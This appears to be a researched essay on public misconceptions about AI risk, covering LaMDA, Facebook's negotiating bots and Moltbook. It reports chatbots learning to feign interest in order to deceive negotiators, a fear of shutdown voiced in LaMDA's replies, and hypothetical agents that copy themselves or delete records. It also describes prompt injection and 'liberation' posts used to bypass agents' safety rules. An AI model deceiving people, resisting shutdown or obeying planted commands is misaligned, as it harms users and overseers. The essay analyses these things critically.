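| Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Cater to people so well that they prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
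| Transform medicine so that people could live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The statement about computers becoming more powerful than people is the closest to *The Terminator*. Almost half the respondents were concerned about it, and more people thought it likely than unlikely. But slightly more were concerned about being replaced or about preferring AI to human company, so the film's plot was not the leading fear. The statement was also vague enough that someone could agree with it without expecting a revolt, and many researchers would agree with it too. The survey used closed questions, which may have inflated the figures.

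Many people say they learn about AI from fiction. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Of these, 40% named films or television shows as a source, almost as many as named television reports (42%) or social media (45%). One American asked whether nobody watches films, since AI in them "ALWAYS ends badly". This answer treats films as if they were past cases, a fallacy that Yudkowsky describes, but one answer does not show how many of the 40% reason this way.

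Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, looked for a direct link between films and beliefs about AI. In spring 2020 they surveyed 1,222 people in the United States, chosen to match the population in age, education and gender. When asked to tick the things they thought AI can do, about half chose "replace human jobs" and 228 (19%) chose "take over the world".

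People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. Nader and colleagues then tried a different measure, whether people thought entertainment depicts AI realistically. Among those who did, 24% believed in a takeover, compared with 19% of those who did not. The researchers report this difference as significant, but with those two groups alone, chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in five. The stronger published result may depend on also counting people who had no opinion about realism.

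The same measure of realism was much more closely linked to other beliefs. Excluding undecided respondents, 42% of those who found AI in entertainment realistic said they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI, compared with 15% of those who found it unrealistic. Those who found it realistic were also more optimistic about the future of AI, by 83% to 64%, and less likely to think that AI can replace jobs or carry out surveillance. People who trust films about AI therefore seem, if anything, too relaxed about its ordinary harms rather than especially frightened.

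These are only associations from a single survey. A person who already thinks AI could be a loving partner will naturally find *Her* more realistic, so the belief may come before the judgement about the film.

To prepare for the survey, Nader and colleagues ran focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas and showed them clips from *Terminator 2* and other films. Only one participant thought a doomsday scenario was realistic, and that person said it would look nothing like the film. The participant said a superintelligent AI that was very smart in one way and "extremely stupid in another way" might destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. This idea, which came up in a discussion that began with Skynet, is close to the researchers' argument about imperfect goals.

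### An experiment with a full-length film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. *Robot and Frank* (2012) is about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012) is a science fiction film with no robots, about a man who claims to have invented a time machine. The students found the two films equally absorbing, so a difference in their answers was unlikely to come from one film being more gripping.

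Afterwards the students answered questions about human-like robots that assist old people. Those who had watched *Robot and Frank* felt they had a clearer idea of what such robots are, by a full point on a five-point scale. The difference was almost as large when they answered again about two weeks later. This is a big and lasting effect for one viewing of a film.

The film did not make them significantly more willing to use such a robot. The researchers did find an indirect path, in which students with a clearer idea of the robots were more likely to feel that the robots suited them, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. But the researchers randomly assigned only the film, so the later steps are correlations, and a student who already liked the idea of robot carers might have scored highly on all of them. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea may also have put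 some students off, which would cancel out the benefit. They also acknowledge that 56 people may have been too few to detect an overall effect.

The questionnaire measured how clear an idea students felt they had of care robots, not whether that idea was correct. The students had learned about care robots from a fictional one, and two weeks later they still felt better informed. A film can apparently make people confident about a technology without teaching them anything true about it.

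The experiment provides little evidence about fear, because the robot in *Robot and Frank* is friendly. Appel and colleagues thought that a film that portrays new technology as a dangerous result of human arrogance might have a more negative effect, but they did not test one. They also asked about care robots, which have little to do with AGI.

### Two presidents and two films

Surveys of the public may miss the viewers with the most influence over policy. Journalists have reported that two American presidents watched films about dangerous computers and acted on them.

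In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer, mistakes it for a games company's and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer cannot tell the game from reality and tries to launch real missiles. The best-known account of Ronald Reagan's reaction is in the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016). According to Kaplan, Reagan watched the film at Camp David in June 1983 and a few days later asked his most senior general whether someone could break into the military's computers that way. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

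The directive is a matter of public record, but the film's contribution to it is less certain. The president signed it fifteen months after asking his question, and specialists had been warning about the weakness since the 1960s. Officials who already wanted a directive may have found the president's interest convenient.

If Kaplan's account is right, the film still prompted a useful question. Reagan asked about a weakness that his staff could check, and their answer did not depend on the plot. The film's computer is closer to the researchers' argument than Skynet is, because it is only trying to win a game. But that part of the film had less effect, since the directive was about keeping intruders out.

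There is better evidence that Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023). The film's villain is the Entity, a sentient AI that has escaped control and sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, watched it with Biden at Camp David and told the Associated Press (AP) about it. The AP report, carried by Fortune (2023), appeared on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI.

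Reed's words do not support the claim that the film led to the order. He said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". This suggests that Biden was worried before he saw the film. The Independent reports that in the months before the order, Biden met his science advisers twice to discuss AI, raised it at two cabinet meetings and questioned technology executives about what it could do. Reed also said, in remarks quoted by the columnist Taylor Millard, that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog and had heard cloned voices. These were made with real AI products and had left him "impressed and alarmed".

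The order also doesn't look like a response to the Entity. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes new safety and security standards for industry and new consumer protections. The White House's later summary, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), adds privacy, equity, workers and competition. A government could want all of this without believing that an AI might become sentient.

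News outlets gave the film a larger role as they retold the story. Two days after the Associated Press report, another article in Fortune said that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023), on Military.com, cited a White House official as saying that the film had partly inspired Biden's latest efforts on AI. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, implied that he hadn't done so before. Millard thought the order might be the only one ever inspired by Tom Cruise.

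Nothing suggests that the film misled Biden, but the headlines may well have misled readers. Anyone who saw only the headlines would conclude that American AI policy began with an action film, and might take the subject less seriously. The film may still have done some good by making the danger vivid to the president. But Reed described a general worry, and his account includes nothing like the specific question Reagan reportedly asked.

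Defence officials have also used *The Terminator* to explain their concerns. Reynolds (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gives two examples from the Pentagon. In 2016 General Paul Selva spoke of the "Terminator conundrum", meaning the problem of knowing what an armed machine with AI will do. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are faster but worse.

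Reynolds argues that such language encourages an arms race and distracts from the AI that armies already use to process data and choose targets. His objection applies better to Work than to Selva. Work's question makes it seem natural to respond to bad machines by building similar ones. Selva used the film's name for a real problem, since nobody should give a weapon to a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. Reynolds's examples come from speeches and testimony, so they show how officials talk about AI, but not whether they would have decided differently without the film.

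## The engineer who said a chatbot was sentient

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, told the *Washington Post* that one of the company's AI systems was sentient. A sentient being can have experiences that feel good or bad. Consciousness is the broader term for having any experience. Films like *The Terminator* had already made the idea of computers becoming conscious familiar, but this claim came from an employee of a leading AI company.

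The system was LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), which Google used to build chatbots and had not released to the public. Lemoine was testing it for prejudice, for example against certain religions, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). In the *Post* article, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, Tiku (2022) describes how Lemoine noticed that LaMDA's answers about religion turned to its own rights and personhood, and pressed further. He said that if he hadn't known it was a computer program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who knew physics.

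### How Lemoine put the conversation together

Lemoine's main evidence was an internal document, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, which reads as one long interview. According to a note at the end, it combines four conversations he had with LaMDA on 28 March 2022 and five that a colleague had two days later. They shortened the text, reordered some exchanges and rewrote some of their own questions, marking each one they rewrote. They kept the wording of LaMDA's replies but sometimes joined several into one. They linked to the full transcripts so that colleagues could check the edits.

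Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* drew attention to the editing of the transcript, but the leading questions are a bigger problem. Near the start, Lemoine wrote that he assumed LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. The reply began "Absolutely". Later he wrote that the purpose of the conversation was to convince more engineers that LaMDA was a person. His colleague compared LaMDA to Johnny 5, a film robot that becomes conscious when lightning strikes it, and the reply included the words "sounds just like me".

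The most famous reply describes a deep fear of being turned off, which would be "exactly like death". Other replies cannot be literally true, such as those about enjoying time with friends and family and sitting quietly every day to meditate. When Lemoine asked why LaMDA made up stories, such as having been in a classroom, the reply was that it was trying to empathize. Anyone who believes the claim about fearing death but not the one about having a family needs a reason to treat them differently, and the interview doesn't provide one.

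The document is more cautious than the headlines about it. It presents LaMDA's sentience as a question nobody could yet answer definitively. It also reports that LaMDA generated different personas in different conversations, and raises the question of whether each persona would have to be sentient separately.

### Google's reply and the press

Google put Lemoine on paid leave in early June for breaking confidentiality. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, the company objected that he had hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and had spoken to a member of a congressional committee. Lemoine disputed part of this, saying that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and that he had only made the introduction (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*).

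A Google spokeswoman said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed the engineer's concerns and that the evidence did not support them. In her statement, quoted by the philosophers Curtis and Savulescu, she added that LaMDA "tends to follow along with prompts and leading questions", and the interview supports this claim.

Google dismissed Lemoine on 22 July. It called his claims "wholly unfounded" but said it fired him for violating employment and data security policies, CNN (2022) reported. A headline such as Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* can suggest that he lost his job for the claim itself.

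Most of the press did not encourage readers to believe Lemoine. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, opened by saying that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Guterl (2022), in *How Blake Lemoine Stuck Up for His Friend, the Machine*, compared some of the mockery he received to the mockery of people who claim to have seen a UFO.

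### Why talk of feelings proves so little

LaMDA had learned to predict which words come next by training on an enormous quantity of human writing. People often write about fear, loneliness and death, and novelists write about computers that don't want to be switched off. A model that predicts such text well has learned how people express feelings and how they usually answer different kinds of questions. When Lemoine asked what LaMDA was afraid of, the likely continuation was a fear, and being turned off was an obvious one in a conversation about a sentient AI.

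Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom Google had fired earlier, said that such systems model how people express intentions in text but do not develop intentions. Popular Science's *Unpacking Google's 'sentient' AI controversy* quotes a post in which Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author, compared these systems to Scrabble players who score points with English words without knowing what they mean. Marcus's comparison looks weaker now that models can solve difficult mathematical problems, but solving a problem isn't evidence of feeling anything.

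LaMDA's replies about its own workings were also unreliable. One was that its code contained variables that tracked its emotions. Lemoine answered that LaMDA was a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and that nobody knew how to find feelings among them.

How people set up a model partly determines what it writes about its own consciousness. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) describes how researchers got language models to claim consciousness and had them rate how conscious they were from 0 to 10. Developers can presumably also get a model to deny being conscious, and that denial would be as poor evidence about its consciousness as the induced claim.

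Training text is full of writing about fear, so a model would learn to produce similar sentences whether or not it had experiences. Those sentences therefore give us almost no reason to raise or lower our estimate that the model feels something. The same is true of the posts about awakening on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became famous in 2026.

LaMDA's words are still persuasive. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which self-reflection and emotional language did more than apparent knowledge to make a chatbot seem conscious. The LaMDA interview is full of self-reflection and emotional language. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* uses Lemoine as an example to point out that technical training does not protect people from this effect.

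### An open question

Lemoine's evidence was bad, but that doesn't mean machines cannot be conscious. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) explains that experts disagree about how to define subjective experience and how to detect it. Some researchers have proposed looking for technical indicators in AI systems, which would at least avoid relying on what a chatbot writes about itself.

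The neuroscientist Anil Seth is among the sceptics. His *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* identifies psychological biases that lead people to overestimate the chance of conscious AI. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* examines LaMDA itself and treats the claim that it is conscious as part of a wider habit of describing software in human terms, which scholars share with journalists. Curtis and Savulescu, however, see nothing that rules out machine consciousness in principle.

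*Three frameworks for AI mentality* gives an argument for taking talk of AI minds more seriously. A good way to predict what ChatGPT will write is to treat it as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals. We predict other people in a similar way, and it works because they have beliefs and goals, so perhaps ChatGPT has something similar. One reply is that the model is only playing a role. A reader can predict what Sherlock Holmes will do from his beliefs and goals, although Holmes doesn't exist. Even if the argument succeeds in showing that ChatGPT has beliefs and goals, it would take a further argument to show that it has feelings.

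The uncertainty has practical consequences. Some researchers think a realistic chance that an AI system has experiences is enough to justify precautions for its welfare, and the AI company Anthropic has begun researching the question. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has called such research "premature, and frankly dangerous". Journalists are therefore also wrong to report as settled fact that no AI system could ever feel anything. They could accurately report that most AI researchers thought it very unlikely that the systems they knew in 2024 could feel anything.

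### How many people think AI is conscious

The best-known figure comes from Colombatto and Fleming's *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024). The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has surveyed Americans about sentient AI several times. Its most recent results are in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026), for which Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis put the same questions to a nationally representative sample and to people recruited through Prolific, a website that many researchers use to find participants. Dreksler and colleagues asked for probabilities, and defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view.

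| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | 300 people in the US | Whether ChatGPT has experiences, and how much | About two-thirds attributed at least some |
| Pauketat and colleagues | 1,099 US adults, nationally representative, late 2024 | Whether sentient robots or AIs exist | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
| Pauketat and colleagues | 1,510 US adults on Prolific, late 2024 | Whether sentient robots or AIs exist | 11% yes, 64% no, 25% not sure |
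| Dreksler and colleagues | Part of a sample of 825 US adults, May 2024 | Chance that AI has subjective experience now | Median 5% |
| Dreksler and colleagues | Part of a sample of 582 AI researchers, May 2024 | Chance that AI has subjective experience now | Median 1% |

The results look contradictory mainly because the questions differ. The University of Waterloo announced the first result in *Is AI conscious?*, whose headline continued "Most people say yes". But the two-thirds include people who attributed only a little experience to ChatGPT, and many of them might have answered "no" or "not sure" to a direct question. The Sentience Institute's figure of 17% is a better estimate of how many Americans believed that sentient AI existed, though it dates from before the models of 2025 and 2026.

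The LaMDA affair does not seem to have changed how many people believe that sentient AI already exists. In 2021, 18% of respondents to a Sentience Institute survey said that it did. In 2023, after the affair and the release of ChatGPT, the figure was 19%, and *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) did not find the change significant. But *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that people became more inclined over those two years to see some kind of mind in AI.

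It is less clear how using chatbots affects these beliefs. Colombatto and Fleming found that the more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. Using it may make it seem conscious, or people who already see it that way may enjoy using it more. The Sentience Institute's two samples suggest the opposite pattern. In the Prolific sample, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample, yet a smaller share of the Prolific sample believed that sentient AI existed. The two groups also differed in education, religion and politics, so this comparison cannot settle the question.

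Some people who say a chatbot is conscious may not believe it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) notes that surveys usually treat such answers as sincere beliefs, although people can say things they don't believe.

Many more people expect conscious AI in the future. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the median member of the public put the chance at 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100, while the median researcher put it at 25% and 70%.

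### Whether consciousness makes AI dangerous

Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without. Among the public, 59% agreed and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed.

A system that could suffer might have reasons of its own to resist the people who control it, so linking sentience with danger is not necessarily a mistake. The misconception is the stronger claim that AI is safe until it becomes conscious, an idea familiar from Skynet's awakening.

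Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to reduce its data storage costs, and the agent deletes the records of patients who have not visited for a year. Some of those patients later die from drugs they are allergic to. Investigators would ask what instructions the agent had and why it had permission to delete records, but they would not need to know whether it felt anything.

After his dismissal, Lemoine said that the chatbot held discriminatory views about some races and religions, and that the people building such systems were blind to the problem (Fortune, 2022). If he was right about the bias, it could harm people whether or not the chatbot was sentient.

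Something can be conscious without being dangerous. Mice are very probably conscious, but they don't threaten human control of the world. A conscious AI with modest abilities and no access to anything important would be no more of a threat. Conversely, a system could meet all three of Bengio and colleagues' conditions for loss of control without being conscious.

LaMDA's supposed fear of being turned off recalls the argument that a capable system would resist shutdown, but that argument depends on planning, not fear. An agent that copies itself to another server and never mentions fear is more worrying than a chatbot that writes movingly about death but can do nothing to prevent it.

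A chatbot's claims about its feelings can still be dangerous because of their effect on people. During the interview, Lemoine promised LaMDA that he would do everything he could to make sure others treated it well, and he later introduced it to a lawyer. Even without feelings, a more capable system might gain human allies in the same way, as Ava does in *Ex Machina*, and they might refuse to let anyone switch it off.

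People who think AI becomes dangerous only when it becomes conscious may also draw false reassurance from experts. In 2022 many researchers told the public that LaMDA was not sentient. They were probably right, but this did not show whether later systems would be safe.

The same confusion could affect policy. In the Sentience Institute's representative sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021. Only 31% of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience, so support depends heavily on the wording and the options. There are good reasons to consider such a ban, including the possibility of creating something that suffers. But it would still allow companies to build a highly capable system with the wrong goals, as long as it felt nothing.

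## Bots said to plot in secret: Facebook in 2017 and Moltbook in 2026

In 2017, news outlets reported that chatbots Facebook had trained to bargain were talking to each other in ways that people could not follow. In 2026, they reported the same about AI agents on a social network called Moltbook. These stories were more alarming than Lemoine's because the programs seemed to be talking without any human involvement, while Lemoine had asked his chatbot leading questions.

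### What the Facebook chatbots did

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues wanted to build a chatbot that could negotiate with people in English. In each negotiation, two players had to divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls between them. Each player knew their own values for the items but not the other player's. The whole set was worth 10 points to each player, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

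The researchers first trained a chatbot to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different things and an algorithm strengthens whatever earns a higher score. The chatbot practised against a second chatbot, and its score was the number of points it won.

This score did not depend on the quality of the English. When the researchers let both chatbots learn from the practice, they drifted away from human language. A strange phrase did not lower a chatbot's score if the other chatbot still responded usefully, and because both were changing, their language could drift together.

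The website Co.Design later printed an exchange that became famous. One chatbot, Bob, wrote "I can can I I everything else". The other, Alice, replied "Balls have zero to me to me to me" and kept repeating "to me". Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates a line much like Bob's as "I'll have three, and you have everything else", so the repeated words may have stood for a number. The paper does not include the exchange or test whether such phrases had a stable meaning, and they may not have amounted to a language.

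To keep the chatbot speaking English, the researchers trained it against a second chatbot that had learned only from human negotiations and was no longer updated. They also added more training in imitating people. The project's purpose was to build chatbots that could talk to people, but the chatbots could score well without that ability, so the drift from English was a mild case of specification gaming.

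Another finding in the paper matters more for AGI risk than the garbled English that made the headlines. Some of the chatbots learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them so that they could concede them later. In one negotiation, only the hats had any value to the chatbot. It asked for everything except the ball, and when the human refused, it offered to take just the hats. The human accepted, and the chatbot got all 10 of its points. Nobody had programmed this tactic. The chatbots learned it because it helped them reach their goal, which is how people who worry about AGI expect deception to arise.

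### How a change of settings became a shutdown

Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI*, by the Indian fact-checkers BOOM, traces the coverage day by day. Facebook announced the research in a blog post on 14 June 2017, and the paper followed two days later. On 14 July, Co.Design published an article headlined *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?* Despite its headline, the article accurately explained that Facebook had decided to make its chatbots use plain English, and it quoted Lewis's reason: "Our interest was having bots who could talk to people".

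The next day Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilization. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called such warnings irresponsible, and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's knowledge of the subject was limited. The quarrel made a story about AI at Facebook more newsworthy, though it had nothing to do with the chatbots.

At the end of July, other websites rewrote the Co.Design article. Inquisitr used the exchange between Bob and Alice in a story that evoked Skynet. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr, and the Indian news agency IANS cited Tech Times. IANS wrongly reported that the incident had happened just after the quarrel, and many Indian outlets relied on its report. The *Independent* reported that Facebook's robots had been "shut down after they start talking to each other in their own language". Many reports left out Lewis's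 explanation and suggested that engineers had shut the bots down out of fear.

Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a Facebook post on 31 July. He objected that journalists had confused changing the parameters of an experiment with unplugging an AI. He added that programs inventing their own languages might alarm outsiders but were a well-established research topic. Two OpenAI researchers, for instance, had published a paper on it that March.

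Mark Wilson, who wrote the Co.Design article, agreed that Facebook had reprogrammed the chatbots. He told BOOM that the engineers probably had to stop them briefly to do so, which may be the only sense in which they were "shut down". The timing also rules out an emergency. The June paper describes the frozen partner as part of the method, so the researchers had dealt with the drift at least six weeks before the headlines about a shutdown.

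### What appeared on Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It resembles the forum Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post and vote, while people watch. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to the files, messages and other programs on its owner's computer. An OpenClaw agent can wake every few hours, read Moltbook and decide whether to post. Its owner can describe a personality for it in advance and tell it what to post at any time.

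Within days, agents were posting about a religion called Crustafarianism, with five tenets and a scripture called the Book of Molt. Others claimed to be conscious or called for a private language. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* describes a manifesto titled "Total Purge", in which an agent named Evil called humans a failure and promised to end their age. The post received tens of thousands of upvotes but little discussion, and another agent mocked it. Futurism reports that the investor Bryan Johnson shared a screenshot of the manifesto.

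Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, called Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". "Takeoff" means AI rapidly improving beyond human control or understanding. Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Praise from two well-known people made the screenshots look like news about AI, although a screenshot doesn't show who wrote a post or what instructions the agent had.

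The headlines followed quickly. The *New York Post* announced that bots were "plotting humanity's downfall", according to Reason (2026). Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* had a headline about a threatened purge of humanity, though it added that some experts suspected a hoax. In *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that experts considered comparisons with Skynet premature, but Fortune published her article under a headline in which the agents "plot to overthrow humans".

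### Who was behind the posts

The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its main database open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a simple script. Anyone could also edit existing posts until the site fixed the problem on 1 February.

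The average of 88 is a poor guide to how many accounts a typical owner had. Gal Nagli of Wiz told the Associated Press that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If the site's total included them, most of Moltbook's claimed accounts came from one researcher's test.

The number of owners also doesn't show whether people or agents wrote the posts. Every agent on Moltbook is meant to have an owner, and one person could run 88 agents that all write their own posts. Wiz showed that the population figure was meaningless and that people could pose as agents, but finding out how often they did required looking at particular posts.

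Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led back to people who were marketing AI messaging apps, and one of these showed an agent's proposal that agents create their own language. The third showed a post that did not exist. Business Today (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review found that the post Karpathy had shared came from a human pretending to be a bot.

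Other people showed how easy such a stunt was. The Daily Dot describes a user who published screenshots of himself telling his agent to post a plan to overthrow humanity. A reporter for Wired posed as a bot with help from ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*

### An attempt to measure human involvement

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate posts that agents made on their own from those that people had prompted. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, covers 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks. Li used timing to tell the posts apart. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so posts they make on their own should come at fairly even intervals, while those prompted by people will come at irregular times.

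Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a value below 0.2. Three gaps of an hour followed by one of 30 hours give a value above 1.5. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% were autonomous by this measure, 55% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The other 82% of all accounts had posted too little to classify.

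Li then used keywords to find the first post on each of six viral themes. A security breach had forced Moltbook offline on 31 January, and owners had to reconnect their agents when it reopened on 3 February. Li reasoned that themes dependent on human effort would become rarer after the restart.

| Theme | Timing of the first account to post | Drop in frequency after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
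| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Promotion of cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| Agents writing about "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook's own instructions |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

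None of the six themes started with a clearly autonomous account, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because Li could classify the timing of only four of the first accounts. Only 15% of classifiable accounts counted as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

Irregular timing does not prove human involvement either. An agent that runs every four hours may not post each time, so the gaps between its posts can be uneven even if its owner does nothing. Li had no posts of known authorship to check the classifications against.

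The keywords were also crude. "Existence" counted as a sign of consciousness, and "humans are" as a sign of hostility. The first post that Li counted as about consciousness discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Even with better keywords, the first account to mention a theme may have had nothing to do with the posts that went viral.

Li relies on the shutdown to confirm the method, but the preprint gives conflicting accounts of what happened. In one passage human-influenced agents return first, and in another autonomous agents resume posting before people do. It also puts the shutdown at 44 hours, although its own dates and times imply about 68.

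The verdict also changed between versions. An earlier version, quoted by Complex, linked only three of the six themes to accounts with irregular timing. Li later added hostility to humans to the list of themes that probably came from humans, because it became so much rarer after the restart. But posts about "my human" also became much rarer, and Li attributes that drop to a disruption of Moltbook's suggested topics, so a large drop does not necessarily mean that humans wrote the posts. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure, with heavy use of AI tools, and says that errors may remain.

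Stewart's findings are better evidence because he traced screenshots to particular people, though he covered only three. Together with the open database, they are enough to reject the claim that Moltbook showed AI agents spontaneously turning against humanity, but they do not show that humans wrote most of the site. By contrast, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction, which was not a safe assumption after Wiz's report.

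### Why a bot might ask for privacy anyway

Language models probably did write some of the strange posts. Like LaMDA, they had learned from a large body of human writing that included stories about AI. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that an agent sent to post on Moltbook will write something that looks like a Reddit comment with science fiction themes. Tech Brew (2026) similarly wrote that any version of Moltbook would probably have included a manifesto about destroying humans.

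Batra suggested another source for the talk of secret languages. He told Kahn that the models had no doubt also trained on news coverage of his 2017 experiment, so "we're hearing an echo of an echo of an echo". If he is right, journalists wrote a misleading story about chatbots with a private language, models trained on that story wrote posts asking for one, and journalists reported the posts as a new discovery. The idea is plausible, but Batra offered no test of it, and science fiction or the marketers' posts could also explain the requests.

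The two episodes had different causes despite their similar headlines. Facebook's chatbots drifted from English, without ever discussing the change, because training rewarded them for scoring points but not for using English. The Moltbook agents discussed secret languages in ordinary English. According to Kahn, their models had finished training and weren't learning from their conversations, so a request for an encrypted channel was probably just a likely thing for a bot to write on such a site.

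### What the debunking missed

Once the screenshots turned out to be unreliable, some critics dismissed the whole episode. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 said that "Everything about Moltbook is hype". *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) approvingly quotes an MIT Technology Review article that called the site "more puppetry than autonomy". In the same passage, an executive at an AI company claims that nothing on Moltbook happens "without explicit human direction". This is true of setting up an agent, but an owner who tells one to visit Moltbook every few hours has not chosen what it reads there or what it does as a result.

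Moltbook's security failures were real. Wiz could read about 35,000 email addresses, the keys that controlled all 1.5 million accounts, and thousands of private conversations, some of which contained passwords for other services. Anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. Moltbook fixed the flaws within hours of Wiz's first message, but nobody can be sure which earlier posts were genuine.

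Open access to the posts was especially dangerous because agents read them. Language models receive both their instructions and their reading material as text, and they can confuse the two. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides a command in an ordinary-looking page, and an agent that reads the page may obey it. One analysis that Kahn cites found hidden commands in 2.6% of Moltbook posts, though this does not show how many agents obeyed them.

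The software developer Simon Willison warned that an agent is at risk if it can see private data, read material from strangers and send messages out, a combination he called a "lethal trifecta" (Nolan, 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*). Many OpenClaw agents met all three conditions, so a thief could have used a single malicious post to instruct them to send over their owners' files. Researchers had also found 14 add-ons for OpenClaw that posed as cryptocurrency tools and infected users' computers.

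Karpathy, whose praise had helped make Moltbook famous, soon warned people about these dangers. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he called it a "dumpster fire" and advised against running such agents on personal computers. He had tried the system only on an isolated machine, and said "even then I was scared". His fear was about people's computers and data, and it did not depend on the agents wanting anything.

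Agents can also influence each other without an attacker. When one agent posts about robot consciousness, the post becomes part of the text that every agent reading it responds to, which makes them more likely to write about the same thing. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites studies in which agents drifted from the roles their owners gave them towards the kinds of posts that attracted upvotes. It also cites reports of posts that used talk of "liberation" to get agents to bypass their safety rules.

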